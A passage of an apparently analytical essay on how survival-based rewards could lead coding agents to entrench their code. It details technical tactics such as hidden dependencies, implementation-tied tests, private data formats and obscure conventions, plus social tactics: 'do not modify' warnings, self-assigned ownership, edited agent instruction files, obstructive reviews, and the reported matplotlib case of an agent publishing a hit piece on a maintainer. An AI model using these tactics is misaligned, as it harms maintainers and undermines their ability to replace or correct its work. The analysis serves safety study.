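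A company that wants to know how long its code will last should still prefer the stable forecast, because it is accurate. But that accuracy doesn't show that 60% of modules deserved to survive, since only 30% would have survived if the forecast had been 0. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey of performative prediction compares stable points to echo chambers. At a stable point, the data give no reason to doubt the model, even if a different model would do better.

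### Reward models that learn from surviving code

A developer could use survival forecasts to train agents without showing the forecasts to maintainers. A reward model trained on which code lasted can score new code immediately, so training doesn't have to wait weeks for a survival reward.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, built something close to this from real use of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They divided about 38,000 conversations into 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to when the agent finished. They defined a segment's survival as the share of the lines it added or modified that remained in the final merged change. Only 4% of segments had a survival label, so they also trained the model to recognise 24 features of the interaction, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user.

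On benchmark tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, choosing the attempt the model rated highest out of eight gave a 73.8% success rate, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned an agent on segments whose code had survived in full. It then solved 50.4% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, up from 46.6%, while fine-tuning on random segments gave 46.2%.

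These results suggest that survival up to the merge is a useful sign of quality. Entrenchment has little time to matter before then. Wang and colleagues also propose using the model as a reward for reinforcement learning, but they tested it only for choosing attempts and training data. They warn that relying on its scores alone could lead to reward hacking, and recommend monitoring the scores for drift.

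The feedback becomes more worrying if the labels cover months after the merge and the developer repeats the process. If bundled date modules have outlasted plain functions, a reward model trained on this history gives bundles higher scores, so agents learn to write more of them. Other files are then adapted to the bundles, which gives maintainers more reason to keep them. The next reward model is trained on that repository and may favour bundles more strongly still, though each model could be accurate about the code it was trained on.

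In the original framework, the data depend only on the deployed model, which isn't true of a repository. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a version in which the new data also depend on the old data. In its simplest form, a fraction of the environment responds to each new model while the rest stays as it was.

Suppose 20% of a company's date modules are bundles, and agents trained with the reward model write bundles 80% of the time. If new modules replace a randomly chosen tenth of the old ones between rounds of retraining, the share of bundles rises to 26% after one round and 31% after two, and passes half after seven. The increase in any single round may not look alarming, and the reward model's test scores may stay high throughout.

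Missing data can make the problem worse. Fybish and Susnjak describe lenders whose later training data include only the loans that an earlier model approved. Similarly, a reward model that gives low scores to plain functions will leave few of them in the repository, so the next reward model will have little evidence to correct the mistake.

The loop doesn't have to favour entrenchment. A reward model that has learned to reward good tests would lead agents to add more well-tested code to repositories. Code from other sources also dilutes the feedback. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a related result for generative models trained on their own output: retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough. Code from other sources offers less protection as agents write more of the code.

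### Learning the outcome or steering it

A model can reduce its error by learning to predict current conditions or by changing those conditions. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, call these learning and steering. If φ is the model already in use and θ is a possible replacement, they write

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

R(φ, θ) is the new model's loss on data the old model produced. The bracketed term is the change in loss due to the new model's effect on the data.

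Suppose the survival forecast is currently 0.6. On the existing data, forecasting 1 would have an error of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the current forecast. But switching to 1 raises survival to 80%, which lowers its error to 0.20. A developer who retrains on past data sees only the error of 0.40 and keeps the forecast at 0.6. A developer who tries both forecasts on separate groups of maintainers and ships the one with the lower error will choose 1. Hardt and colleagues list A/B testing among the ways a firm can steer, and it doesn't require anyone to plan the steering.

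Retraining on data that earlier models influenced is passive feedback. The model affects its future data, but each update treats the data as given. Active steering occurs when training or selection rewards a model for its effect on the outcome. A survival reward encourages active steering, whether the agent keeps its code in place by improving it or by making it harder to replace.

Rewarding survival also encourages steering more directly than an accuracy score does. Suppose maintainers give the forecast much less weight and keep modules with probability 0.54 + 0.1θ. The stable forecast is still 0.6, but the forecast that scores best on accuracy is now 0.6125, so a model scored on accuracy has almost nothing to gain by exaggerating. A model rewarded for survival would still do best by forecasting 1, which raises survival from 60% to 64%.

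Scoring code with a fixed reward model at merge time falls between passive feedback and active steering. The agent gains nothing by blocking a rival module later, because it already has its score. But it can still earn credit for features that made earlier code hard to replace. The developer also reintroduces steering if they compare several reward models and keep the one whose agents write the longest-lasting code.

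### How much influence one agent has

Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it can cause in the people who use its system:

P = sup over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here u is a participant, z(u) is that participant's data under current conditions, and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm took action f. The function dist measures the difference between z(u) and z_f(u), and "sup" means the largest value that any available action can reach or approach.

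For the survival forecast, each u could be a module, and z(u) the probability that its maintainer keeps it. Changing the forecast from 0.6 to 1 raises that probability by 0.2, and changing it from 0.6 to 0 lowers the probability by 0.3. The forecaster's power is the larger of these changes, 0.3. If the forecaster covers only a tenth of the company's modules and has no effect on the others, its power over the whole codebase is 0.03.

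Great power requires both a strong effect on individual decisions and an effect on a large share of all decisions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a thought experiment in which Google supplies 80% of a shopping-comparison site's search visitors, and 70% of those arrive while the site is in one of the top two positions. Moving the site down the page diverts about 53% of that 70%, so Google can influence roughly 30% of the traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53).

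An agent that writes one module for a team that reviews everything carefully has little power by this measure. It has much more if it writes most of the code, reviews proposed replacements and advises maintainers on what is safe to delete. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with no power can't reduce its prediction error by steering, and that a firm's power limits how much it can gain. They don't give a threshold for "enough" power.

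Competition reduces the incentive. Hardt and colleagues consider firms that share the same users equally and all try to minimise their error. As the number of firms grows, their predictions approach a stable point. If the firms collude, they choose the same optimum as a monopoly. In the survival example, a single forecaster chooses a forecast of 1. Two forecasters that share the influence equally and are scored on the same code settle at 0.70, and ten settle at about 0.61.

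Ten coding agents may not act as ten independent competitors, though, if they are copies of one model or if developers trained them with the same reward model. They could push maintainers in the same direction without communicating. Using one model to write code, review it and forecast its survival also concentrates power, even if a separate agent does each job.

Good alternatives reduce power too. In one model by Hardt and colleagues, a firm's power depends on how much better its service is than users' other options, and it falls to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes. That result assumes users can switch freely. Entrenchment makes switching harder, so a second agent may help less if only the first can safely change its own code.

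### Learning from maintainers who react

These theories are better developed than the evidence for them. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records how the data change across a range of deployed models. Most experiments take an existing dataset and add an assumed reaction to the model. Collecting real data is slow because people may take years to respond, and each deployment shows the effects of only one model. The shape of D(θ) for a codebase is therefore largely guesswork.

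*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what a developer can learn from a sample of people who react to predictions. In its worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions and the wider population does the opposite. Suppose a pilot team reads a forecast that 60% of its modules will survive, and keeps 60%. Teams that never see the forecast might keep only 40%, and the pilot data would not show that the forecast was wrong for them.

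Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how large such errors can be. They find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, which they illustrate with employment records from Germany, where predictions of long-term unemployment can determine who gets job training. As the employment agency assigns more people to training, the guarantee on how well its model will work elsewhere gets weaker. Similarly, the more maintainers rely on survival forecasts, the harder it is to tell from their decisions how long the code would otherwise have lasted.

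Developers can recover some of this information by experiment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that recording and randomising predictions can make it possible to separate their effect from other causes. For example, a company could hide the forecasts for a random selection of modules and compare their survival rate with that of the others.

### Influence and the drive to use it

Performative prediction and auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) both describe models that change their own data. Perdomo and colleagues take as given how the data respond to a model and work out which models are stable or optimal. Krueger and colleagues study whether a particular training method would lead a learner to exploit that response.

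In the survival example, the incentive to forecast 1 exists however the company trains its model. Ordinary retraining hides the incentive, and the forecast settles at 0.6, but choosing between models by their error after deployment can reveal it. Krueger and colleagues say that a performance metric specifies only the ends, and that the choice of learning algorithm helps determine the means. A developer who knew D(θ) would therefore know how much an agent could gain by influencing maintainers, but not whether training would teach it to do so.

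## Technical ways to make code hard to replace

An agent can keep its code in place without influencing maintainers directly, by making the code harder or riskier to replace. There are at least six ways to do this, not counting tactics aimed at the people and agents who might propose a rival. Each resembles ordinary engineering, and agents already write some code of this kind with no known survival reward. The rates at which they do so show how much existing behavior a survival reward could reinforce, but they aren't evidence that the agents had an incentive to entrench anything.

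### Spreading dependencies

A file depends on the date module if it can't work without it. Replacing the module takes more work when more files depend on it and when those files rely on more details of what it returns, so the bundle is harder to replace than the plain function.

An agent could increase both the number of modules that depend on its code and the assumptions about that code built into them. While working on payment reminders, it might make the logging code import its date module just to print today's date, which the programming language can already do. It might also pass the date module's whole bundle of fields between other modules, so that files that don't need to read dates from text still depend on those fields.

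An agent can make its code harder to replace by making other code depend on it. This resembles code reuse, which is usually good practice because a bug in shared code needs fixing only once. A reviewer can see the dependencies that an agent adds in its own change and ask, for example, why the logging code needs a date parser, but can't see the ones that colleagues will add later.

Agents don't seem especially inclined to centralise code this way. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents chains of five tasks in established Python libraries, where the reference solutions called existing functions. Even the best of eight model and harness combinations failed to call 24% of the library functions that the reference solutions used. Some of the agents' alternatives may have been reasonable, but a survival reward that favoured widely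 shared modules would work against this habit of passing over existing functions.

### Behaviour that callers come to rely on

Hyrum's law is the observation that once an interface has enough users, someone will depend on each of its observable behaviors, even those not guaranteed in its documentation. It is named after Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google.

Suppose the date module returns a blank for "31 February", although its documentation doesn't mention impossible dates. The billing code starts asking the customer again whenever it gets a blank, and the tax reports start using the invoice date instead. A rival module that stops with an error might be better designed and could pass all thirty original tests, but it would break both. Whoever writes the rival has to discover the undocumented behaviour and reproduce it, possibly including the bugs.

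All code has some accidental behaviour, but an agent would entrench its module by exposing more than the job requires. The bundle does this when it returns a number identifying the format it guessed. If the reminder system starts checking for format 7 to work out which customers are American, every replacement has to guess formats the same way and give them the same numbers.

Programmers often return extra details in case a caller needs them, and careful maintainers avoid breaking callers, so an agent that does both looks helpful and responsible. A reviewer can see the extra fields in a change but not who will rely on them later. Agents also create this kind of hidden behaviour by accident, such as the differences in error handling that Patel and colleagues found.

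A company can reduce the cost by running the old and new modules on several years of real invoices and listing every difference in their output. An agent could do much of this cheaply. The comparison would still miss uses outside the repository, such as a customer's own accounting software that reads the format code.

### Tests tied to the implementation

A behavioural test of a date module passes in "3/4/26" and checks which date comes back, while an implementation test might check that the module calls a function named `guess_format` exactly once. A replacement without that function fails the implementation test even if it gets every date right. Fifty such tests could make a good replacement appear to have fifty faults.

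Programmers often write tests like this with mocks, which stand in for other parts of a program and can record how the code uses them. Mocks have legitimate uses, such as testing the payment reminders without emailing real customers. A reviewer can tell which kind of tests they are by reading them, but a long list of passing tests looks diligent, so a hurried reviewer may not look closely.

The evidence that agents overuse mocks is mixed. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in TypeScript, JavaScript and Python projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of agent commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits. The difference was smaller within repositories. The median rates were 36% for agent commits and 28% for others in projects with at least 50 agent commits, and 27% and 24% in projects with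 10 to 49.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests by agents and developers within 391 Java repositories and found no clear difference in how often their new tests created mocks. The odds ratio for agents relative to developers was 0.85, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.19. The count excludes mocks shared by a whole group of tests. Mocks are only a rough sign of the problem, because a test can use one and still check the right behaviour.

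Models may write tests that follow the code too closely. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) reports that models wrote worse tests for programs after the programs were rewritten in ways that didn't change their behavior. This suggests that the models relied on how the code looked as well as on how it behaved. But the tests were new ones, written for the rewritten programs, so the experiment doesn't show that the old tests would have blocked the rewrite.

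Agents also tend to leave old tests in place. Milanese and colleagues compared agent-supported pull requests with human ones of the same size in the same repository. The agent-supported ones were about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to add a test, about 5 to 8 points less likely to change an existing one, and 1 to 4 points less likely to delete one. If that continues, anyone replacing a module will have more old tests to sort through.

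Those tests may not deter another agent for long. In one case from *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode all repaired the three tests that a code change had broken, but none updated an outdated test that still passed. Agents find failing tests easily, so fifty failures may deter a busy person more than they deter an agent. But the agent might rewrite a test that was protecting something the company needed.

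### Stored data that is costly to migrate

So far, the date module has been hard to replace because of code, which a company can usually change and change back. Stored data is harder to change. Suppose the agent saves its bundle in the company's database, packing the format code and the customer's original text into one field. After three years, the database holds two million invoices in that form. Either a replacement module has to read the old format indefinitely, or someone has to convert every record.

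Conversion is risky because the invoicing system has to keep running while it happens. Backups and exported files may still be in the old format afterwards. A mistake may also destroy information, and restoring the old code won't recover it.

There are good reasons to store more than a plain date. An auditor might want to see exactly what the customer typed, so keeping the original text in its own clearly labelled field could be sensible. But the private format adds unnecessary work. A reviewer can see this tactic in a single change, because the agent has to add a field or alter what goes into one. It is also easiest to object then, because there are no records to convert yet.

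It is unclear how often agents do this by accident. The available benchmarks mostly cover code and tests, and an agent working on a fresh copy of a repository never has to migrate accumulated customer data.

### Copies and sheer volume

An agent could also duplicate date-reading code, perhaps with separate versions for billing, tax reports and reminders. When the company expands to Britain, someone has to find and change all three. If they miss the one for tax reports, it will still read 3/4/26 as 4 March while the billing code reads it as 3 April.

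Copying code can make each copy easier to replace, but it makes the behaviour harder to replace everywhere. If a program has three separate date readers instead of a shared one, fewer files depend on each, so any one of them is easier to delete. Programmers sometimes copy a few lines on purpose for that reason. A survival reward that counted lines could also count each copy separately, so the agent would still be rewarded for the remaining copies after one was replaced.

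Agents often duplicate code. Ma and colleagues counted new code as a duplicate if it bypassed an existing function but called at least 80% of the functions that the existing one called. The share of task chains containing a duplicate rose from 13.8% by the first task to 50.8% by the fifth, while the share of tests that agents passed barely changed.

The rise looks worse than it is, because a chain that contains one duplicate is counted at every later step. If each step independently had a 13.8% chance of adding a duplicate to a chain, 52% of chains would contain one by the fifth step. The drop in reuse is a stronger sign of decline. Agents called 83.9% of the relevant functions from their own earlier work in the second task and 69.1% in the fifth, although they opened nearly all of them each time.

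Reviewers can easily miss duplication because a change shows the new function but not the old one it repeats. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored each pull request in one Python project by the closest match between a new function and an existing one. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.287 and humans' averaged 0.153. Pull requests with more new functions have more chances of a close match, so the score may partly reflect their size.

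In a wider set of projects, Huang and colleagues found that reviewers' comments were, if anything, less negative about agents' pull requests. They suggest that plausible-looking code hides the duplication, but they didn't check whether the reviewers had noticed it. Reviewers do sometimes point to code outside the change they are reviewing. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that they did so more often in larger repositories, for both human and agent pull requests.

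A short list of existing functions can help a model reuse them. When Ma and colleagues gave one model a list of the functions it had already written and encouraged it to use them, it called 68% of the relevant ones, up from 30% with no list. When they gave it the complete source code instead, it called 29%.

### Structure that only its author follows easily

The date module might label its formats with the numbers 1 to 17, with no explanation, and format 9 might mean "American, unless the customer joined before 2024". A function called `fx2` might work only if another function has run first. Another programmer could work this out, but it would take time and they might get it wrong.

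Specialised names and conventions are often useful. For example, a team that works with tax rules every day may reasonably use short names that confuse newcomers. A reviewer can see an unexplained convention in a single change, but a reviewing agent built on the same model as the agent that wrote the code may treat the convention as normal and approve it.

Obscure names make code harder for models to understand. In an experiment by Le and colleagues, cited in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026), replacing meaningful names with uninformative ones reduced GPT-4o's accuracy at summarising code from 87.3% to 58.7%. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and it had to answer in one go, whereas a coding agent can run the code and explore the codebase.

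To gain an author-specific advantage, the agent would also have to understand its own conventions better than its rivals do. There is little sign that this happens by default, since the agents that Pan and colleagues tested did no better on their own earlier code than on the developers'. But an agent could create this advantage by explaining its seventeen formats only in private notes that its successors can read and other agents can't.

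### How much untidy code agents already write

SlopCodeBench, by Orlanski and colleagues, is the most detailed study of what happens when agents build on their own work. It contains 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching Python code, then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, and later for more complicated searches and three more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the program will have to undo many of them to support the other languages.

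The instructions describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design. The agent never sees the tests, and it starts each stage with the code from the previous stage but no memory of the conversation.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they give each function f a weight:

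mass(f) = C(f) × √L(f)

C is the number of independent paths through the function, and L is its number of lines. Erosion is the mass of all functions with C above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

Suppose the date module has one function with 12 paths and 100 lines, for a mass of 120. It also has four helpers, each with 3 paths and 25 lines, for a mass of 15 each, or 60 together. Erosion is then 120/180, or 67%.

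That is close to the agents' average of 68%, compared with an average of 34% across 473 human-maintained Python repositories. Average verbosity was 44% for agents and 19% for the human repositories. Verbosity rose in 75.5% of the agents' runs. In one of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, writing out nearly identical code for each of seven options.

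Instructing GPT-5.5 to avoid wasteful patterns reduced erosion in its code from 49% to 21% and verbosity from 32% to 21%. But the model also solved fewer stages, down from 14.8% to 9.2%. Even with these instructions, the code from most models tested got worse from stage to stage.

Untidy code can still be easy to replace. Every program in SlopCodeBench has a clear description of its outside behaviour, so a rival could write a replacement without reading the original code. A tangled date module is also easy to replace if other code calls it only through a simple function. The benchmark is better evidence of how hard agents' code is to modify than of how hard it is to replace.

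*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub repositories that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar ones that didn't. Adoption raised the total complexity of a codebase by 41.6% and the number of warnings from an automated code checker by 30.3%. It had no clear effect on the share of duplicated lines.

Much of this happened because the projects had more code. In a separate analysis that accounted for codebase size, adoption raised complexity by about 9% and had no clear effect on warnings. Developers added much more code for about two months and then returned to their usual pace, but the extra complexity remained. He et al. also estimate that higher complexity slowed later development. Today's agents are far more capable than those tools, so the exact figures may no longer apply.

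### Does untidy code deter a replacement?

If rival agents struggled with messy code, ordinary mess would protect existing code from replacement. Trivedi and Schmitt tested part of this with six pairs of repositories. The two versions in each pair had the same behavior and architecture, but one was tidier. Agents made the pairs by either cleaning up a messy repository or degrading a tidy one, for example by duplicating logic and adding code that never ran.

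Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. It passed about as many of the hidden tests on the tidier code (91.3%) as on the messier code (92.1%). But on the tidier code it read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often.

The reduction came mainly from tasks that spanned several modules, where the agent read 10.7% fewer tokens. For tasks inside one very complicated function or class, it read 1.8% more in the tidier code, probably because the cleanup had spread the same logic over more places. Even a 10% reduction is small compared with the variation between runs. When the agent repeated the same task on the same code, the run that read the most tokens typically read about 2.5 times as many as the run that read the fewest.

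A difference this small would rarely persuade a company to keep a worse date module. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, whose software they used to define tidy code, so they had no obvious reason to understate the benefits of tidiness. But they tested only one model in detail, and they asked it to add features, not to replace modules. Because both versions of the code had the same architecture, the experiment also didn't measure the effect of having forty dependent files or two million stored invoices, which are more likely to get in the way of a replacement.

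Untidy code may deter people from replacing it even when it doesn't deter agents, because a maintainer who can't follow the old module may not trust an agent's claim that the new one does the same job.

### Which tactics training would find first

The table ranks the tactics by how easily models could learn them in training, given what models already do, and separately by how much a determined rival would have to undo. Both rankings are judgements. In the first, 1 is the easiest to learn, and in the second, 1 is the longest-lasting.

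| Tactic | Ease of finding | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Copies and volume | 1: agents duplicate code often | 4: copies persist until someone looks for them |
| Exposing extra behaviour | 2: a common design choice | 2: callers may be unknown or outside the company |
| Tests tied to the implementation | 3: agents write many tests, some of this kind | 6: a maintainer can delete or rewrite them |
| Structure only the author follows | 4: obscurity is easy, but an advantage for the author is harder | 5: better models can work it out |
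| Spreading dependencies | 5: agents often bypass shared code, and others must adopt the module | 3: every dependent file may need changes |
| Costly data formats | 6: only some tasks involve stored data, and the cost builds slowly | 1: records can outlast the code that wrote them |

Copying is easy for an agent to discover but does little to protect the original code, so training would strengthen it mainly under a reward that counts lines. Exposing extra behaviour is probably the greater concern, because it is among the easiest methods to discover and among the most protective. If an agent's code returns a few unnecessary fields, other people's code can come to depend on them, which makes the original harder to replace.

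Better coding agents should make tactics that work inside a repository less effective. An agent that can reliably edit and test forty files in an hour makes the bundle much easier to remove. But it can't as easily change the software of a customer who relies on format 7, or recover the original text from an invoice that recorded only the module's guess.

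## Ways to discourage competing changes

An agent can also keep its code in place by discouraging the people and agents who might replace it. In the earlier model, the plain date function survives 70% of the time, because a rival worth switching to appears the other 30%. If something blocks two thirds of those rivals regardless of their quality, the function survives 90% of the time. This is the same survival rate as the bundle's, although the code itself is no harder to replace than before. The company's expected value falls from 6.45 to 6.15.

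Some tactics stop anyone from proposing a competing change, and others make maintainers less likely to accept one. An agent can add a warning, an ownership rule or an instruction in the same pull request as its code, so even a survival reward limited to that session could reinforce these tactics. If the agent rejects a competing change or argues with a maintainer, it usually does so much later, so only a reward that also covers later sessions could reinforce that behavior.

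### Warnings and ownership rules

Suppose the agent puts a comment at the top of the date module: "Critical for tax reports. Do not modify." The comment makes changing the module look riskier but doesn't help anyone change it safely, so an engineer who reads it may well work around the module in other files. A good warning would explain why the tax reports treat 29 February differently and name the test that covers it, so the next person knows what a replacement has to preserve.

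Comments can influence other agents too. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) planted comments in source files and made them look like they came from maintainers. Models sometimes followed these comments and wrote insecure code. A comment asking agents to leave a file alone is a much milder request, so an agent has less reason to refuse it.

Claims about the code can also sway a model that is choosing between two versions. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, kept the code the same and changed only the surrounding prompt, for example by appealing to authority or describing one version as refined. Several of these cues pushed models towards the version the cue favoured, whether or not it was better. Because the cues were outside the code, the closest equivalent for a coding agent is probably its pull request description.

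An agent can use ownership rules to add an approval step to competing changes. If it lists itself, or the person who runs it, as the code owner of the date module, a rival may need that owner's approval, which can be slow even if the owner never refuses. The same rule is proper engineering when the maintainers choose it.

Projects have good reasons to limit competing work, such as saving volunteers from reviewing two versions of one fix. The *Contributing guide* for Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, asks contributors to help with an existing pull request instead of opening a second one for the same issue, and maintainers may close duplicates. An agent could exploit a rule like this by quickly opening a weak pull request to claim an issue. Matplotlib allows a new attempt if the old one is stalled or unlikely to work and its author doesn't respond, but an agent can respond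 within minutes for as long as somebody keeps it running. Matplotlib avoids this problem by banning agents from opening pull requests.

### Instructions for later agents

Many coding agents start a session by reading an instruction file in the repository, which might explain how to run the tests or name variables. An agent with permission to edit that file could add "Always use the date module. Never write another date parser." Later agents would rarely propose an alternative. This is harder for a maintainer to notice than a hostile review, because there is no rejected pull request to show which alternatives the rule prevented.

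Most of that instruction is good advice. Ma and colleagues found that a model reused far more of its existing functions when it was given a list of them and encouraged to use them. Telling agents to use the module for everyday work prevents duplicates and still allows the module to be replaced. The maintainer should decide whether to forbid alternatives, because the maintainer can give a reason and drop the rule when that reason no longer applies.

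### The matplotlib incident

The best-documented case of an agent putting pressure on a maintainer happened in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, described it in four blog posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun had opened a pull request for a small speed improvement. According to the developer Simon Willison (2026), the agent was responding to an issue labelled "Good first issue". In the first post, which the AI Incident Database republished, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib required a human who understood the change to be involved in any new code, so closing the pull request was routine.

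The agent replied with a link to an article of about 1,100 words that it had published about Shambaugh, and added, as Willison quotes it, "Judge the code, not the coder." The agent had looked through Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and searched the internet for his personal information. The article accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, and presented invented details as facts. A second article listed lessons such as "Fight back". The agent later apologised, but kept submitting code to other projects.

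The article didn't get the code merged. In the second post, Shambaugh explains that the maintainers had reserved the issue for newcomers, and that writing it up had taken longer than making the change would have. They later decided that the improvement was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having, so they wouldn't have merged it from anyone. But the article did persuade some readers, and about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. Larson (2026) points out in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* that Shambaugh was only applying the project's published policy.

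It is still uncertain how much the agent did on its own. Shambaugh reports in the third post that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours into that period. The person running the agent then came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder (2026) also reported.

Shambaugh's fourth post gives the operator's account, which nobody has been able to verify. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running autonomous agents, and the operator switched between models from several companies. The agent's job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, open pull requests and blog about the work. When it reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and told the agent to "act more professional"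 only after the complaints started. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI.

The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right, but no instruction to attack anyone. The agent read this file at the start of each session and could edit it. The operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared, so the agent may have written it. An agent could also add such a line to a repository's instruction file unnoticed if it can edit the file and nobody checks the file's history.

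The incident shows that an agent can use social pressure to promote its code, with almost no effort from whoever runs it. It isn't a case of entrenchment, because the agent's code had never been merged and there is no sign that anyone had rewarded the agent for code survival.

An agent could use the same method against a maintainer who wants to delete its code. It wouldn't have to win every argument, because a maintainer who expects a public fight may put off the deletion. Milder pressure is probably a more realistic worry. An agent can write ten careful objections to a rival date module in a minute, and a volunteer may need an evening to answer them. Some of those objections may be right, and an author who shows that a replacement gets British dates wrong is helping the project. Objections become obstruction when they continue after the maintainer has answered them or are about the person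 instead of the code.

### Agents that review their rivals

A reviewing agent can protect its code more directly by rejecting a rival date module, or by asking for revisions until the contributor gives up. Contributors who expect this may not bother to write a competing module. Strict review is appropriate for code that feeds the tax reports, provided the agent would hold its own changes to the same standard.

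Agents already review much of the code that agents write. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and humans, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that agents alone reviewed 57.6% of the agent-written pull requests that got a review. Humans alone reviewed 8.1%, and both reviewed the rest. Even when humans take part, they may not review the code independently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues in which people often steered the agent instead.

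A reviewing agent may be able to block a competing change just by raising doubts about it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that they were more likely to withhold approval from AI-written changes than from human-written ones when some uncertainty remained. If another agent wrote the competing change, an unanswered question about, for example, how it handles leap years might be enough to stop it. However, the survey recorded what practitioners said they would do, and they may be less cautious when a deadline is near.

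Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, looked for signs that AI reviewers treat their own product's work differently. Of the 248,641 agent-written pull requests they found with an AI review, 84% had at least one review from the product that wrote the code. Three of the four reviewers they compared left 58–65% more comments on their own product's pull requests than on others, and the fourth left about the same number. This doesn't look like leniency, but it isn't good evidence of strictness either, because a minority of pull requests with very many comments accounts for most of the difference, and the two groups of pull requests may differ in size and difficulty. One product can also run several models, so the model that reviewed the code may not be the one that wrote it.

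### Do models favour their own code?

*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested for favouritism more directly. A model saw two solutions to a short Python problem, one of them its own, and had to choose the better one without being told who wrote either. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution in 75.2% of comparisons with DeepSeek-V3.

Claude's solutions may have been better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) warns that studies often confuse self-preference with a real difference in quality. Barkhordar and Thapa therefore had a third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge the same pairs, and it chose Claude's solutions 63.4% of the time. That left an apparent self-preference of 11.8 percentage points.

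Much of Claude's preference for its own code was a preference for documentation. When only one solution included a docstring (a short description of what a function does), Claude chose that one 84% of the time. It chose the documented solution 76% of the time even when comparing Gemini's code with DeepSeek's. Claude showed no preference for its own code over Gemini's, which is also documented.

Barkhordar and Thapa then normalised the code with a program that removed docstrings, comments and type labels and gave local variables generic names, without changing which solutions passed their tests. Claude's preference for its own code disappeared (−1.1 points). The models were also poor at recognising their own work. When asked whether they had written a single solution, they scored between 49% and 58% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

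These results are fairly reassuring, but most of the models were small or fast, and their solutions averaged 7 to 20 lines. A stronger model might recognise its own style in a 2,000-line module. Normalised solutions still carry signs of who wrote them, since a simple program trained for the purpose could identify the author of most of them.

Other experiments did find self-preference. Khullar and colleagues had ten models rate code patches and other actions. Models tended to rate a patch more favourably when it appeared in their own earlier output than when a user presented the same patch in a new conversation. The increase was larger for broken patches. In one comparison, the chance of rating a working patch above a broken one fell from 99% in a new conversation to 92% when the patch was in the model's previous turn. Simply telling the model it had written the patch made little difference.

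It is probably a bad idea to ask an agent that has just edited the date module whether a colleague's replacement for it is better. Starting a new session for the review should avoid most of the agent's bias toward its own code. However, the experiment had models rate single patches rather than choose between their own code and a replacement.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found that models associated positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. When the researchers told a model that it was a competing model, it usually preferred that competitor instead. These tests weren't about code, and Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that stating who wrote code has little effect on its rating. Names may still affect reviews in other ways, and commits often carry an agent's name, which a company can easily hide from a reviewing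 agent.

Using another company's model as the reviewer helps only if that model is good enough at reviewing. Otherwise, it can break more solutions than it fixes. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Codex running GPT-5.5 reviewed solutions by Claude Opus 4.7, fixing 3 that had failed and breaking 13 that had worked. When Claude reviewed its own solutions, it fixed 3 and broke 3. When it reviewed Codex's, it fixed 26 and broke 5.

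### How a shared taste protects existing code

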